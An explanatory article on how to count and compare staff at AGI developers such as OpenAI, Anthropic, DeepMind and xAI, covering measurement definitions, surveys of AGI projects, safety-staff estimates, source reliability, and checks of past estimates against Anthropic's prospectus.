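# How to compare team sizes across AGI development efforts, and why headcount says little about progress

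## Why people compare the staff of AGI projects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, though no definition is generally accepted. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists some of the candidates: a machine that can pass for a human, a machine with consciousness, human-level performance on cognitive tasks, and the ability to do economically valuable work. Narrow AI, by contrast, works in only one field. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov but could do almost nothing else.

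People compare the staff of AGI developers because developers publish little about their methods or budgets, while staff numbers are easier to find through company statements, the press and LinkedIn profiles. A "developer" here is any organisation, or division of one, that builds AI models with the aim of general ability. The best known are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and divisions of larger companies, such as Google's DeepMind. University groups, non-profits, government institutes and a few hobbyists also work on AGI.

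Staff, money and compute (computing power) are inputs to AI development, while a more capable model is a result. In *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI describes labour and compute as inputs that companies scale up to improve their technology. Its database lists staff counts alongside revenue, funding and spending on compute. How much additional staff improve a model depends partly on what work they do. Hiring 500 salespeople, for example, increases a company's headcount but does not directly improve its model.

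### Five terms for counting people

A hypothetical lab employs ten people on 1 January. Six develop and train models, two of them half-time. The other four employees, a lawyer and three salespeople, work full-time. Another forty people label the lab's training data through an outside firm.

- *Headcount* is the number of people a developer employs on a given date, whatever their job. The lab's headcount is 10.
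- A *full-time equivalent* is one person's full working time, so two half-time people make one. The lab has 9 full-time equivalents.
- A *person-year* is one person working for one year. It measures effort that accumulates over time. If nothing changes for three years, the lab puts in 27 person-years.
- *Research staff* are the people whose main work is to develop or train models, including research engineers. The lab has 6, or 5 full-time equivalents.
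- A *contractor* works for a developer without being its employee. The forty labellers are contractors, and the headcount leaves out every one of them.

A journalist could report the size of this lab as 5, 6, 9, 10 or 50 people and be right each time.

### Four questions, and the measure each one needs

People often quote staff numbers because they want to know which developer is ahead. The proper measure of that is how well the developers' models perform on the same tests at the same date, and headcount is only a stand-in. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) recorded the size of projects for two reasons. Larger projects may be better able to build AGI, and a game-theoretic model of an AGI race, by Armstrong and colleagues, gives a higher risk of catastrophe when the racers are about equally capable,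 because a project in a close race gains more by skimping on safety. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum wanted to measure each project's capacity to build AGI. But capacity depends on staff talent, funding, computing power and management, which projects often do not report, and on whether the technical approach can work at all, which experts dispute. They used size instead, warning that it "may be an imperfect or even misleading proxy".

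Other people want to know how fast the effort is growing. They need counts of the same kind of people, made by the same rule on two dates. The absolute number hardly matters, because a count that misses a tenth of the staff every year still gives the right growth rate. If "effort" means research, research staff in full-time equivalents make a better series than headcount, which also includes the people a developer hires to sell and support a successful product. Compute belongs beside the staff series because it can grow at a quite different rate.

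The number of people needed to build AGI depends on how long they work, so the effort is better measured in person-years. Fifty people working for ten years and five hundred working for one year put in the same amount of work, though they might not get equally far. No project has built AGI by any agreed standard, so the total effort required is unknown. One way to reason about it is from the effort the whole field has accumulated, which doesn't involve any one company's current headcount. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a forecast that does this. It takes 1956 as the main starting date for serious AI research and treats each further step in some research input, such as a calendar year or a doubling of the compute used to develop AI systems, as a trial that may succeed or fail. With calendar years, and on the forecast's preferred assumptions, a 1 in X chance of success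 in the first year corresponds to a chance of about 50% over the first X years. If the first year's chance were 1 in 100, AGI would be about as likely as not within a century of the start.

The fourth question is whether safety work is understaffed. Answering it requires knowing how many research staff work on safety, how many work on other things, and roughly how much safety work there is to do. Total headcount provides at most the denominator for the share of staff working on safety. The 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues is more relevant, but they counted projects rather than people. Of 72 projects, they found 18 with dedicated efforts on AGI safety, 12 that acknowledged the issue without such efforts, and 4 that dismissed it. They found too little information to judge the other 38. A project with one safety researcher among a hundred staff could fall in the same category as a project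 with fifty safety researchers.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

Wang (2007) recounts in *Artificial General Intelligence* that AI research began with human-comparable intelligence as its ultimate goal, but the ambitious early projects that aimed at it all failed. Most of the field moved on to narrower, more practical problems. Those who still surveyed AGI work compared the technical designs of selected systems and did not try to list everyone.

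Baum (2017) tried to compare AGI projects by size in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. Working at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), Baum searched journals, conference proceedings, websites and the press for every active AGI project and found 45. Size was one of seven attributes in the survey, along with others such as nationality, military connections and stated goals. According to GCRI's summary, most projects were small to medium, and the three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic effort based in Lausanne. Baum judged size informally, without fixed ranges, and classed projects with too little information as "unspecified".

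For the 2020 update Fitzgerald and colleagues dropped the "unspecified" class and set approximate ranges of full-time personnel. They also searched more widely, adding Crunchbase (a database of companies) and GitHub (a site where programmers share code), and then went back to work out which of the newly found projects had already been active in 2017. That gives three sets of projects, all sorted by the 2020 rules:

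| Size class | Full-time personnel (approx.) | Active in 2017, as found in 2017 | Active in 2017, as found by 2020 | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Small-medium | 5 to 15 | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium-large | 30 to 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All | | 45 | 70 | 72 |

Counted by the same method, the number of AGI projects rose only from 70 to 72 in the three years between the two surveys. The headline figures, 45 and 72, suggest growth of 60%, but nearly all of that came from better searching, which turned up small projects. Of the 39 projects that were new to the 2020 survey, 25 were small, 12 small-medium and only 2 medium. They were new because Baum had missed them earlier, not because the field had shifted towards small teams. Big projects are easier to find, so one would expect the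 earlier survey to miss small ones.

Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned size classes mainly by personnel, but they also weighed part-time staff, outside collaborators, publications, funding and "AGI accomplishments", so a project could land in a different class from the one its staff alone would have given it. This is reasonable for a general impression of how big a project is, but the classes can't be used to test whether bigger projects achieve more, because achievement already counts towards size. Where a project listed no personnel, they inferred the number from LinkedIn, and where an organisation did other things besides AGI, they tried to judge the AGI part alone. Ten projects got a different size in 2020 than Baum had given them, all because the method had changed. One of these was OpenCog, an open-source project, which went from medium-large to medium.

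The top size class also has no upper limit. The smallest projects were one person's side project, amounting to less than one full-time worker, while the largest had over 100 full-time staff. But any project with more than about 50 people counts as "large", so a project could grow tenfold within that class and the table would not show it.

The four large projects of 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic projects in Lausanne, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. Fitzgerald and colleagues included the Lausanne projects because they counted brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a biological brain on a computer, as a type of AGI. Heninger's *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (2025) names six frontier AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepMind, Meta's AI division and DeepSeek. Of the four large projects of 2020, only DeepMind and OpenAI are on that list. Three of the six companies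 did not exist in 2020, so no ranking by size could have identified them. I would call this a mixed record for size as a guide to who would lead, though the sample is very small.

### The hiring boom of 2023

By 2023 the leading companies had outgrown any scale that stops at 50. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported how four AI companies had grown in the course of that year, and what each had raised from investors in total:

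| Company | Staff early in 2023 | Staff later in 2023 | Growth | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | 2.1 times | $11 billion |
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 3.5 times | over $7 billion |
| Cohere | 150 | 275 | 1.8 times | $435 million |
| Synthesia | 139 | 300 | 2.2 times | $156 million |

These figures are useful for judging how fast the effort was growing. Companies that were already well funded grew to nearly twice their size or more within a year, and Anthropic more than tripled its staff. But growth rates depend on starting size. Anthropic had a higher growth rate than OpenAI even though it added fewer people, 215 compared with 395.

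The same figures are a poor guide to who was ahead. Anthropic and Synthesia both ended up with 300 staff, but Anthropic was building large language models to rival OpenAI's and had raised about 45 times as much money as Synthesia, which ran a platform for making videos. A ranking by staff would have placed both companies just above Cohere, another developer of language models.

### Why a staff trend is not a forecast

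Some people extrapolate from growth rates like these. Heninger, writing for a training programme for AI safety researchers, collected staff estimates for the frontier companies, mostly from market research firms, and fitted a constant growth rate to each. Heninger estimated that Anthropic's staff, then about 2,300, was growing by a factor of 2.4 each year and that OpenAI's was doubling. If Anthropic kept growing at that rate, it would have 11,000 employees in July 2027, 160,000 in July 2030 and 2.4 million in July 2033, more than Walmart employs today.

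Heninger then used staff counts that Epoch AI had gathered from media reports. By those counts, Anthropic's staff was growing by a factor of 3 each year instead of 2.4. At that rate, Anthropic would have 14,000 employees in 2027, close to the earlier figure, but 9.4 million in 2033, which is more than the 6.4 million people employed by the entire US technology industry.

A modest disagreement about the present thus becomes a gap of seven million people in eight years. OpenAI's figure for 2033 changes even more proportionally, from 1.8 million to 180,000, because the media reports imply both a smaller staff and slower growth. The choice of source also determines which company is projected to be larger two years on. For July 2027, the market research data gives OpenAI more than twice Anthropic's staff, while the media data gives Anthropic nearly twice OpenAI's.

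Heninger calls this kind of extrapolation reckless and shows why by extending the curves to 2047, when Anthropic would employ 600 billion people. Growth has to slow before then, but estimating when requires looking beyond the staff numbers to the company's funding and the work available for its staff. Heninger saw no hard limit on hiring before 2033 and thought money would run short first. If the capital flowing into Anthropic kept growing at its recent rate of 3.5 times a year, the company would have taken in about $520 trillion by July 2033, slightly more than all the wealth in the world.

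## Deciding whom to count

Heninger's two sets of figures give different headcounts for the same companies. Bad sources can cause such a gap, but accurate sources can differ just as widely if they count different people. Anyone counting an AI developer's staff makes four choices, often without noticing: where the organisation ends, which jobs to include, how to treat people on another firm's payroll, and which date or period to use. The best choices depend on the question, but they have to be the same for every developer compared.

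### Where the organisation ends

OpenAI's whole business is AI, whereas Google DeepMind is one division of a company that also runs search, advertising and other businesses. Comparing OpenAI with all of Google would include many people who don't work on AI models. For a company like Google, Epoch AI therefore counts the main AI division, if it does most of the company's AI work.

Epoch AI warns that this still isn't a like-for-like comparison. Many OpenAI employees are in support roles, and the people who do the same jobs for Google DeepMind may work elsewhere in Google, where the count would miss them. For example, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found little about sales in DeepMind's job advertisements, because Google's existing sales organisation distributes the Gemini models, whereas OpenAI has to hire its own salespeople.

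Suppose two developers each have 1,000 people building models and each need another 1,000 for sales, office operations and legal work. The first is an independent company, so it employs all 2,000. The second is a division whose parent company does everything except build models, so it employs 1,000. A ranking by staff would show the first developer as twice the size of the second, although the same amount of work goes into both.

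An AI division's headcount can also be too low, since it may leave out employees elsewhere in the company who do AI research or build AI products. There is no reason to expect this undercount to cancel the overcount.

The advantage of counting the whole company is that companies often publish that number and nobody has to judge who belongs in it. Counting the division gets closer to the AI work. To compare research effort, it is better still to leave out sales and support staff on both sides. This requires some knowledge of OpenAI's job mix, but the alternative, adding the missing support staff to DeepMind's count, would require guessing how many of Google's lawyers and salespeople work on DeepMind's behalf.

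xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that makes the Grok chatbot, is a harder case because its boundary moved twice in eleven months. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the document that a company files before selling shares to the public, xAI acquired the owner of the social network X on 28 March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. The name has changed as well. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported the new one in July, while The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* refers to the "SpaceX Super Intelligence group". A search for people who list "xAI" as their employer may miss some of the staff for that reason alone.

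Someone looking up the size of this developer today could count everyone at SpaceX, which has over 22,000 full-time employees, many of whom build rockets or make satellites for Starlink, its internet service. A narrower count would include only SpaceX's AI unit, but Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) notes that this unit contains both X and xAI, so it includes the people who sell advertising on a social network. The narrowest count would include only the people who develop and train Grok. This is the one to use in a comparison with other AI labs, but it is also the hardest to make from outside, because SpaceX's statement about its workforce gives a single total for the whole company.

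Mergers also complicate measurements of growth. If a developer with 1,000 employees buys a social network with 2,000, its headcount triples without anyone new working on its models. SpaceX dealt with the same problem in its accounts by recalculating earlier years as if xAI and X had already belonged to it. A staff series should be similarly consistent, either including X's employees both before and after March 2025 or leaving them out throughout.

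### Which jobs to include

People often compare large AI efforts to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. At its peak in mid-1944, the project employed roughly 130,000 people. About two thirds were construction workers, and most of the others operated the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, had a few thousand staff at most.

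Comparing 130,000 with an AI company's headcount would therefore be a mistake, because most of the people who build the company's data centres, its equivalent of the construction workers, work for other firms. But counting only Los Alamos would also be misleading, because producing the uranium and plutonium was a large part of the problem, and the designs would have been useless without them. The total measures how many people the whole project took, while the laboratory's staff measures how many worked on the design.

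For AI developers, the usual options are to count everyone or to count only research staff. Counting everyone requires no judgement about what anybody does, and it includes people who help indirectly, such as salespeople whose customers pay for the computing power. Counting only research staff is closer to the work that improves models, but companies rarely publish the job information it requires. Job titles don't always help, since labs use vague ones such as "member of technical staff".

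#### What job postings can show

Denain and Hutcheson tried to learn about the labs from their hiring pages. In early March 2026 they gathered the open roles at the leading labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and looked at what kind of work each role involved. For Anthropic and OpenAI they also compared the mix with that of a year earlier:

| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
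|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Part of that: technical help for customers adopting AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

OpenAI was advertising four sales-related roles for every research role. Its 21 openings for chip development were 3% of the total, which implies roughly 700 openings, only about 50 of them in research.

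These figures don't show that 7% of OpenAI's employees are researchers. Denain and Hutcheson point out that postings describe the roles a company wants to fill, and that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet. One advertisement for a research engineer could also lead to ten hires or to none.

Even if every posting led to exactly one hire, the mix of new roles could be very different from the mix of existing staff. Suppose a lab with 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, advertises 200 roles, 14 of them (7%) in research, and fills them all. If nobody leaves, it would then have 414 researchers among 1,200 employees, or about 35%. Using the share of postings to estimate the share of staff would understate the proportion of researchers by a factor of about five. Jobs with high turnover will also appear on hiring pages more often than their share of the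 staff would suggest.

The postings do show the direction of hiring. If the two companies fill these roles in roughly the advertised proportions, most of their new employees will not be researchers. Their total headcount could then grow much faster than their research staff.

It is also not always clear who counts as research staff. Anthropic was advertising for people to build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on during training. Those people help to train models, so they belong among research staff even if their job title is "engineer". OpenAI's chip designers are engineers too, but they mainly work on hardware. Whoever makes the count has to decide such cases one by one and apply the same decision to every lab.

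#### Counting safety staff

The choice of jobs matters even more when the question is about a small group. For the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*), Olson (2026) asked four leading labs how many people they had working on making AI safe. When the labs declined to give numbers, Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work, and identified 373 across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was a little over 3% of the labs' estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

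Glass.ai defined safety broadly, including work on aligning AI with human values, on security and on preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also counted people with generic titles who might work on safety, "fellows" on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Many bug bounty participants are not employees in the ordinary sense, so counting them as safety staff while dividing by the number of employees overstates the safety share. But the search must also have missed people whose online profiles don't mention safety, and Olson acknowledges that the result is a rough approximation.

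OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates of their safety staff were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the true number. This is a reasonable objection to counting by job title. If 500 engineers each spend one day a week on safety, the lab has the equivalent of 100 people working on it full-time, even though a count of safety staff would include none of them. But a lab could use the same argument to claim almost any number, and outsiders can't check it unless the lab publishes how its staff divide their time.

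The share also depends on the denominator. The 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half of them were research staff, the same 373 people would be nearly 7% of research staff. The share of all employees describes how a company divides its hiring between safety and everything else, but the share of research staff is more useful for judging whether safety research is keeping up with other research. One lab's share of all employees is not comparable with another lab's share of research staff.

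### People on another firm's payroll

AI developers need people to label data, write example answers and judge models' answers. Some developers employ these people directly, and others contract an outside firm to provide them. The work is similar either way, but only direct employment adds to the developer's headcount.

xAI does much of this work itself. When Denain and Hutcheson looked at the hiring pages, xAI had 27 open roles for work on human data, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated roles for human labellers. Those three also use human labelling at scale, but Denain and Hutcheson write that labs other than xAI tend to outsource it or to keep the hiring less visible.

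The number of data annotators can be large enough to change a ranking. In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 of its annotators, whom it calls AI tutors. They were the company's largest team. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, following a report by Business Insider, puts the team at 1,500 before the cut and about 1,000 after. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*, xAI was cutting generalist tutors and planned to expand its specialist team tenfold.

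Suppose one lab employs 1,500 annotators and 1,000 other people, while a rival employs 1,000 people and buys the same amount of annotation from a contractor. The first lab has a headcount of 2,500 and the second has 1,000. If each then cuts its annotation by a third, the first lab's headcount falls by a fifth and the second's stays the same. A journalist might report a crisis at the first lab and stability at its rival, although both made the same decision.

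There are three reasonable ways to deal with this:

- Count employees only, annotators included. The figures are the easiest to find, but labs that outsource will look smaller than they are.
- Leave annotators out everywhere. This works well for comparing research staff, because it no longer matters who employs the annotators. It does understate the total work that goes into a model.
- Add outside workers to the employees, in full-time equivalents. This is the right method for estimating total effort, but the information is scarce. The conversion matters because many contractors work part-time: 1,000 people who label data for ten hours a week amount to 250 full-time workers on a 40-hour week.

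Epoch AI looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff and tries to leave out workers such as part-time data contractors, though it says the companies' figures are not always consistent. It also cautions that its numbers don't measure exactly how much labour each company uses, since companies differ in what they outsource.

Labelling is only one example. OpenAI was hiring for 21 roles in its chip programme, while Anthropic, which doesn't develop its own chips, had no such openings. Anthropic was hiring people to oversee outside firms that design and build data centres. It also rents computing power from a competitor, xAI, and Social Media Today reports that it will pay $15 billion a year for access to xAI's Colossus data centres. The people who run those data centres count as staff of SpaceX or its contractors, even when Anthropic is using the machines. AI agents now do some of the work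 that staff used to do, but no company includes them in its headcount.

### One date, one year or the whole project

Team size can be measured as headcount on a single date, person-years since the project started, or the average number of people over a year. These measures can rank the same projects differently.

Suppose Project A has employed 200 people throughout the last five years. Project B started two years ago with nobody and grew steadily, to 100 people by the end of its first year and 260 by the end of its second. Everyone on both projects works full-time.

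| Measure at the end of year five | Project A | Project B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the last day | 200 | 260 | B |
| Average over the last year | 200 | 180 | A |
| Person-years since the start | 1,000 | 230 | A |

Project B has more people than Project A now, but it had fewer on average during the past year because it started that year with 100. It has also accumulated less than a quarter as many person-years. If both projects stayed at their present size, Project B would need nearly thirteen years to catch up. If it kept adding 160 people a year instead, it would overtake Project A in the third year.

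A count on one date is enough to compare present capacity, but a developer's output over a year, such as papers or models, should be compared with its average headcount for that year. The Information's figures for 2023 imply that OpenAI averaged about 570 people and Anthropic about 190, if both grew steadily between the two counts. That makes OpenAI about 3 times Anthropic's size on average, compared with 4.4 times at the start and 2.6 times at the end. Dividing Anthropic's output over that period by its final staff of 300, rather than by its average, would make each employee look more than a third less productive.

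Fast growth also makes old figures misleading. Anthropic's staff was tripling every year, according to the media counts Heninger used. At that rate, a six-month-old figure would be about 42% too low, and comparing it with a current figure for another company could easily rank the two companies in the wrong order. Epoch AI records both the date a staff count applies to and the date the source reported it.

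Some published totals count everyone employed at any point during a period, which none of these three measures does. Epoch AI's earliest figure for OpenAI, 52 people in 2016, comes from a tax form on which OpenAI, then a non-profit, had to state how many individuals it employed during the calendar year. Epoch AI dates the figure 31 December, but it includes anyone who joined in January and left in June, so the number employed on that date can't have been higher and may well have been lower. The difference is minor for a small organisation with few departures, but high turnover made it large for the Manhattan Project. Estimates of everyone who worked on the project at some point run to half a million or more, several times the number employed at the peak.

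Layoffs can make a headcount ambiguous even on a single date. The tutors xAI dismissed on 12 September 2025 were to be paid until their contracts ended on 30 November, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. A payroll count on 1 October would therefore have included about 500 people xAI had already dismissed.

Of the three measures, person-years are the most sensitive to how the organisation's boundary is drawn. Counting xAI from its founding in 2023 would cover a few years of work on Grok, but counting the whole merged company would add X's years as Twitter and more than two decades of rocket engineering at SpaceX.

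## Where staff numbers come from and how far to trust them

Published staff numbers for AI developers come from five main kinds of source. The table ranks these sources by how likely their numbers are to be accurate for whatever they measure.

| Rank and source | What it measures | Who has a reason to shade it | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Securities filing | Employees of the whole company on a stated date, usually rounded | The company, which is selling shares, though investors can sue over false statements | The number clashes with others in the filing or changes in an amendment |
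| 2. UK company accounts | Average number of employees over a financial year, in one legal entity | The company, though it has little to gain | Staff costs per head look absurd |
| 3. Company statement | Whatever the speaker has in mind, often without an exact date | The company, in either direction | A later filing gives a different number |
| 4. Leak to the press | What an insider or a document said, perhaps months before publication | The person leaking it | Two outlets disagree, or the count jumps between reports |
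| 5. Estimate from online profiles | People whose profiles name the employer, adjusted by a method that is usually secret | The firm selling the data, which gains by having a number for every company, however poor the data | The count stays flat at a growing company, or salaries look wrong |

### Filings and company accounts

A private American company doesn't have to publish its headcount, but it normally gives one in the registration statement (Form S-1) that it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, Anthropic reported about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, with growth of about 170% over the last year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees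 as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives the same two counts, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites page 228 of the filing for the later one. All three took their figures from the filing, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the counts are right.

The SEC doesn't vouch for the headcount. The cover of Anthropic's *S-1* says that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, warns that its information is not complete and may change. But a company about to sell shares has lawyers checking its prospectus, and it would gain little from lying about a number that its payroll records could disprove.

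OpenAI has no public equivalent. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public that year. Anyone comparing the two companies in 2026 must therefore compare a number from the top of the ranking with one from lower down.

OpenAI does publish the accounts of its British subsidiary. UK law requires a company to state the average of its monthly employee numbers over the financial year. For OpenAI's UK subsidiary, that average was 110 in 2025.

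The subsidiary's 2025 average of 110 employees is probably accurate, but it is easy to misuse. Anyone who took it for the size of the whole company would be wrong by a factor of about forty, since OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to the Financial Times. It is also a poor guide to OpenAI's current size in London, which Ingham puts at roughly 200 people in April 2026, nearly twice the 2025 average. Both figures can be right. If the subsidiary had started 2025 with 50 people and grown steadily to 170 by December, its average would have been 110, and at the same pace it would have passed 200 by April. Another company in the group may also employ some of the London staff.

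Accounts also include staff costs, which help check the headcount. OpenAI's UK arm spent £258 million on staff in 2025, including £168 million in share awards. That is about £2.3 million per person, with wages and salaries alone averaging about £794,000. These sums are extraordinary but possible for a company competing for AI researchers. Dividing the same costs by the April 2026 headcount of 200 would give £1.3 million each, but that figure is meaningless because the costs are for 2025.

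### Statements, leaks and Epoch AI's ratings

Company statements and press reports are less formal, but for Anthropic they have held up well. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year. The prospectus gives about 940 for the end of December 2024, a 1% difference that rounding or a few departures could explain. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, the source of The Information's figures for 2023, also put Anthropic at 300 late that year. This is a small sample, and it includes no case where a company had something embarrassing to hide.

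Epoch AI's database is the most convenient collection of such counts. It relies on public reports and leaves out proprietary databases, so that anyone can trace a number to its origin. You, Croxton and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Documentation*, define three ratings that Epoch AI attaches to each count:

- "Confident" means that a primary or official source gives a specific figure.
- "Likely" means that the source is reliable but secondary, such as a credible news report.
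- "Uncertain" means that the source is less credible, or that the claim itself is very uncertain.

By these definitions, Anthropic's 5,300 would be "Confident" and the Financial Times' 4,500 for OpenAI would be "Likely". You et al. label a number "media report" only when it comes exclusively from the press, usually through an insider or leaked documents. A number from a prospectus is still a company disclosure when a newspaper repeats it.

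A rating such as "Confident" or "Likely" doesn't give a margin of error or guarantee that the count measures what a reader assumes. For example, Epoch AI rates the figure of 52 employees from OpenAI's tax form for 2016 as "Confident", though that figure isn't a headcount on any one date. Epoch AI also warns against treating any single data point as completely reliable, since companies sometimes make false claims despite the legal risk.

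The data are also sparse. In September 2025 the database held 40 staff counts for seven companies, and some of those covered only a division or a single type of job. Epoch AI had to estimate the current staff of OpenAI and Anthropic for its work on revenue per employee because reported counts appear only sporadically. A smooth line on a chart of AI company staff may therefore be based on only a few actual counts.

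### Testing earlier estimates against Anthropic's prospectus

Before October 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could check online estimates of its headcount. Readers can now check them against the prospectus for at least two dates.

The headcount for September 2025 has to be calculated. Growth of 170% means that staff multiplied by 2.7, and 5,300 divided by 2.7 is about 1,960. Both inputs are rounded, so if growth was between 165% and 175% and the final count between 5,250 and 5,350, the September 2025 headcount was between about 1,910 and 2,020.

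Revenue provides a check on this. thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026 as $35 billion, and IBTimes UK reports that revenue had grown by about 1,200%, or 13-fold, so the previous year's revenue was about $2.7 billion. EconoTimes gives revenue per employee for that earlier year as $1.4 million, which implies about 1,920 employees. All these numbers come from the same filing, so the check can't show whether Anthropic counted its staff correctly, but it does confirm that the 170% refers to the period it seems to.

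Anthropic's staff series then looks like this:

| Date | Employees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | Press report |
| Late 2023 | 300 | Press report |
| November 2024 | 950 | Chief executive's statement |
| 31 December 2024 | about 940 | Prospectus |
| 30 September 2025 | about 1,960 | Calculated from the prospectus |
| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | Prospectus |

Growth is steady from the end of 2024 onwards. Staff roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2025, a rate equivalent to 2.7 times per year, and grew at that same rate over the following twelve months.

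The estimates in circulation for September 2024 ranged from 870 to 2,847, and those for September 2025 from 2,500 to 3,500:

| Estimate | Date it was for | Figure to test it against | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | September 2024 | 940 (end of 2024) | 7% too low |
| 2,847 | September 2024 | 940 (end of 2024) | 203% too high |
| 2,500 | September 2025 | 1,960 | 28% too high |
| 3,500 | September 2025 | 1,960 | 79% too high |

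The test for 2024 is inexact because the prospectus figure is for three months later. Anthropic was growing fast that year, so it probably had fewer than 940 people in September. If so, the estimate of 870 might have been correct or even slightly high, and the estimate of 2,847 would be further off than the table shows.

We can also measure these errors in time. If growth was steady, Anthropic reached 2,500 employees around the end of December 2025 and 3,500 around the end of April 2026, so the two estimates for September 2025 were about three and seven months early. The estimate of 2,847 was more than sixteen months early, since Anthropic didn't reach that size until about February 2026.

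The errors are worse when someone uses the estimates to calculate growth. Comparing the lowest citable estimate for 2024 with the highest for 2025 suggests that Anthropic's staff quadrupled in a year, while comparing the highest for 2024 with the lowest for 2025 suggests that it shrank by 12%. In fact it at least doubled, unless Anthropic lost staff in the last months of 2024.

A missing date can mislead in a similar way. Contrary Research gives Anthropic 1,097 employees "as of 2025". On the steady growth described above, this would have been right briefly around the end of February, but 44% too low by the end of September. Contrary Research also calls the figure a 471% increase since 2022, which implies 192 employees that year, whereas Pasricha gives only 85 at the start of 2023.

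#### Market research against press reports

Heninger's two growth curves for Anthropic, in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, allow a more systematic test. It is possible to follow both back from their projections for July 2027 and compare them with the prospectus:

| | Market research curve | Epoch AI curve | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection for July 2027 | 11,000 | 14,000 | |
| Growth per year | 2.4 times | 3 times | 2.7 times |
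| Value at end of September 2025 | 2,380 (21% too high) | 2,050 (5% too high) | 1,960 |
| Value at end of September 2026 | 5,700 (8% too high) | 6,140 (16% too high) | 5,300 |

The curve based on public reports was much more accurate for 2025, when both sets of figures were recent. By 2026 the market research curve was more accurate, but only because it had started too high and risen too slowly, and these errors partly cancelled. Neither curve did badly for a one-year forecast.

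Heninger found that market research firms often gave higher numbers than the press, but didn't know why, since the firms don't publish their methods. Counting contractors as employees would raise the numbers, and so would counting people who have left but haven't updated their profiles. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had cautioned against the higher numbers for the company, and he seems to have been right. On the market research curve, OpenAI's staff would double every year and reach more than 22,000 in July 2027. That implies at least 8,700 people in March 2026, nearly twice what the Financial Times reported for that month.

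### An estimate that gave OpenAI 464 employees

Estimates from online data can also be far too low. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* (2025) gives a figure of 464 as of December 2025. That is 90% below the Financial Times' figure of 4,500 three months later, a gap too large for hiring in between to plausibly explain.

The likely cause is the name. OpenAI OpCo LLC is one legal entity within the OpenAI group. A firm that estimates staff from online profiles has to decide which company each person works for, based on whatever that person typed in the "employer" box. Nearly everyone at OpenAI would type "OpenAI". If the firm's database has separate entries for "OpenAI" and "OpenAI OpCo", most of the staff will end up under the first and only a few leftovers under the second. The entry for OpenAI OpCo would then have a description of the whole company attached to a headcount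 for a small part of it. Revelio Labs doesn't explain its matching there, so this is an inference, but several of its other numbers support it:

- The headcount hardly changes. It is 467 in 2023, 403 in 2024 and 463 in 2025. By Pasricha's count, OpenAI more than doubled its staff within 2023 alone.
- The average salary is $75,500. In the UK accounts it is about £794,000, more than ten times as much. OpenAI's British staff may be unusually well paid, but a gap this wide suggests that the profiles belong to different people.
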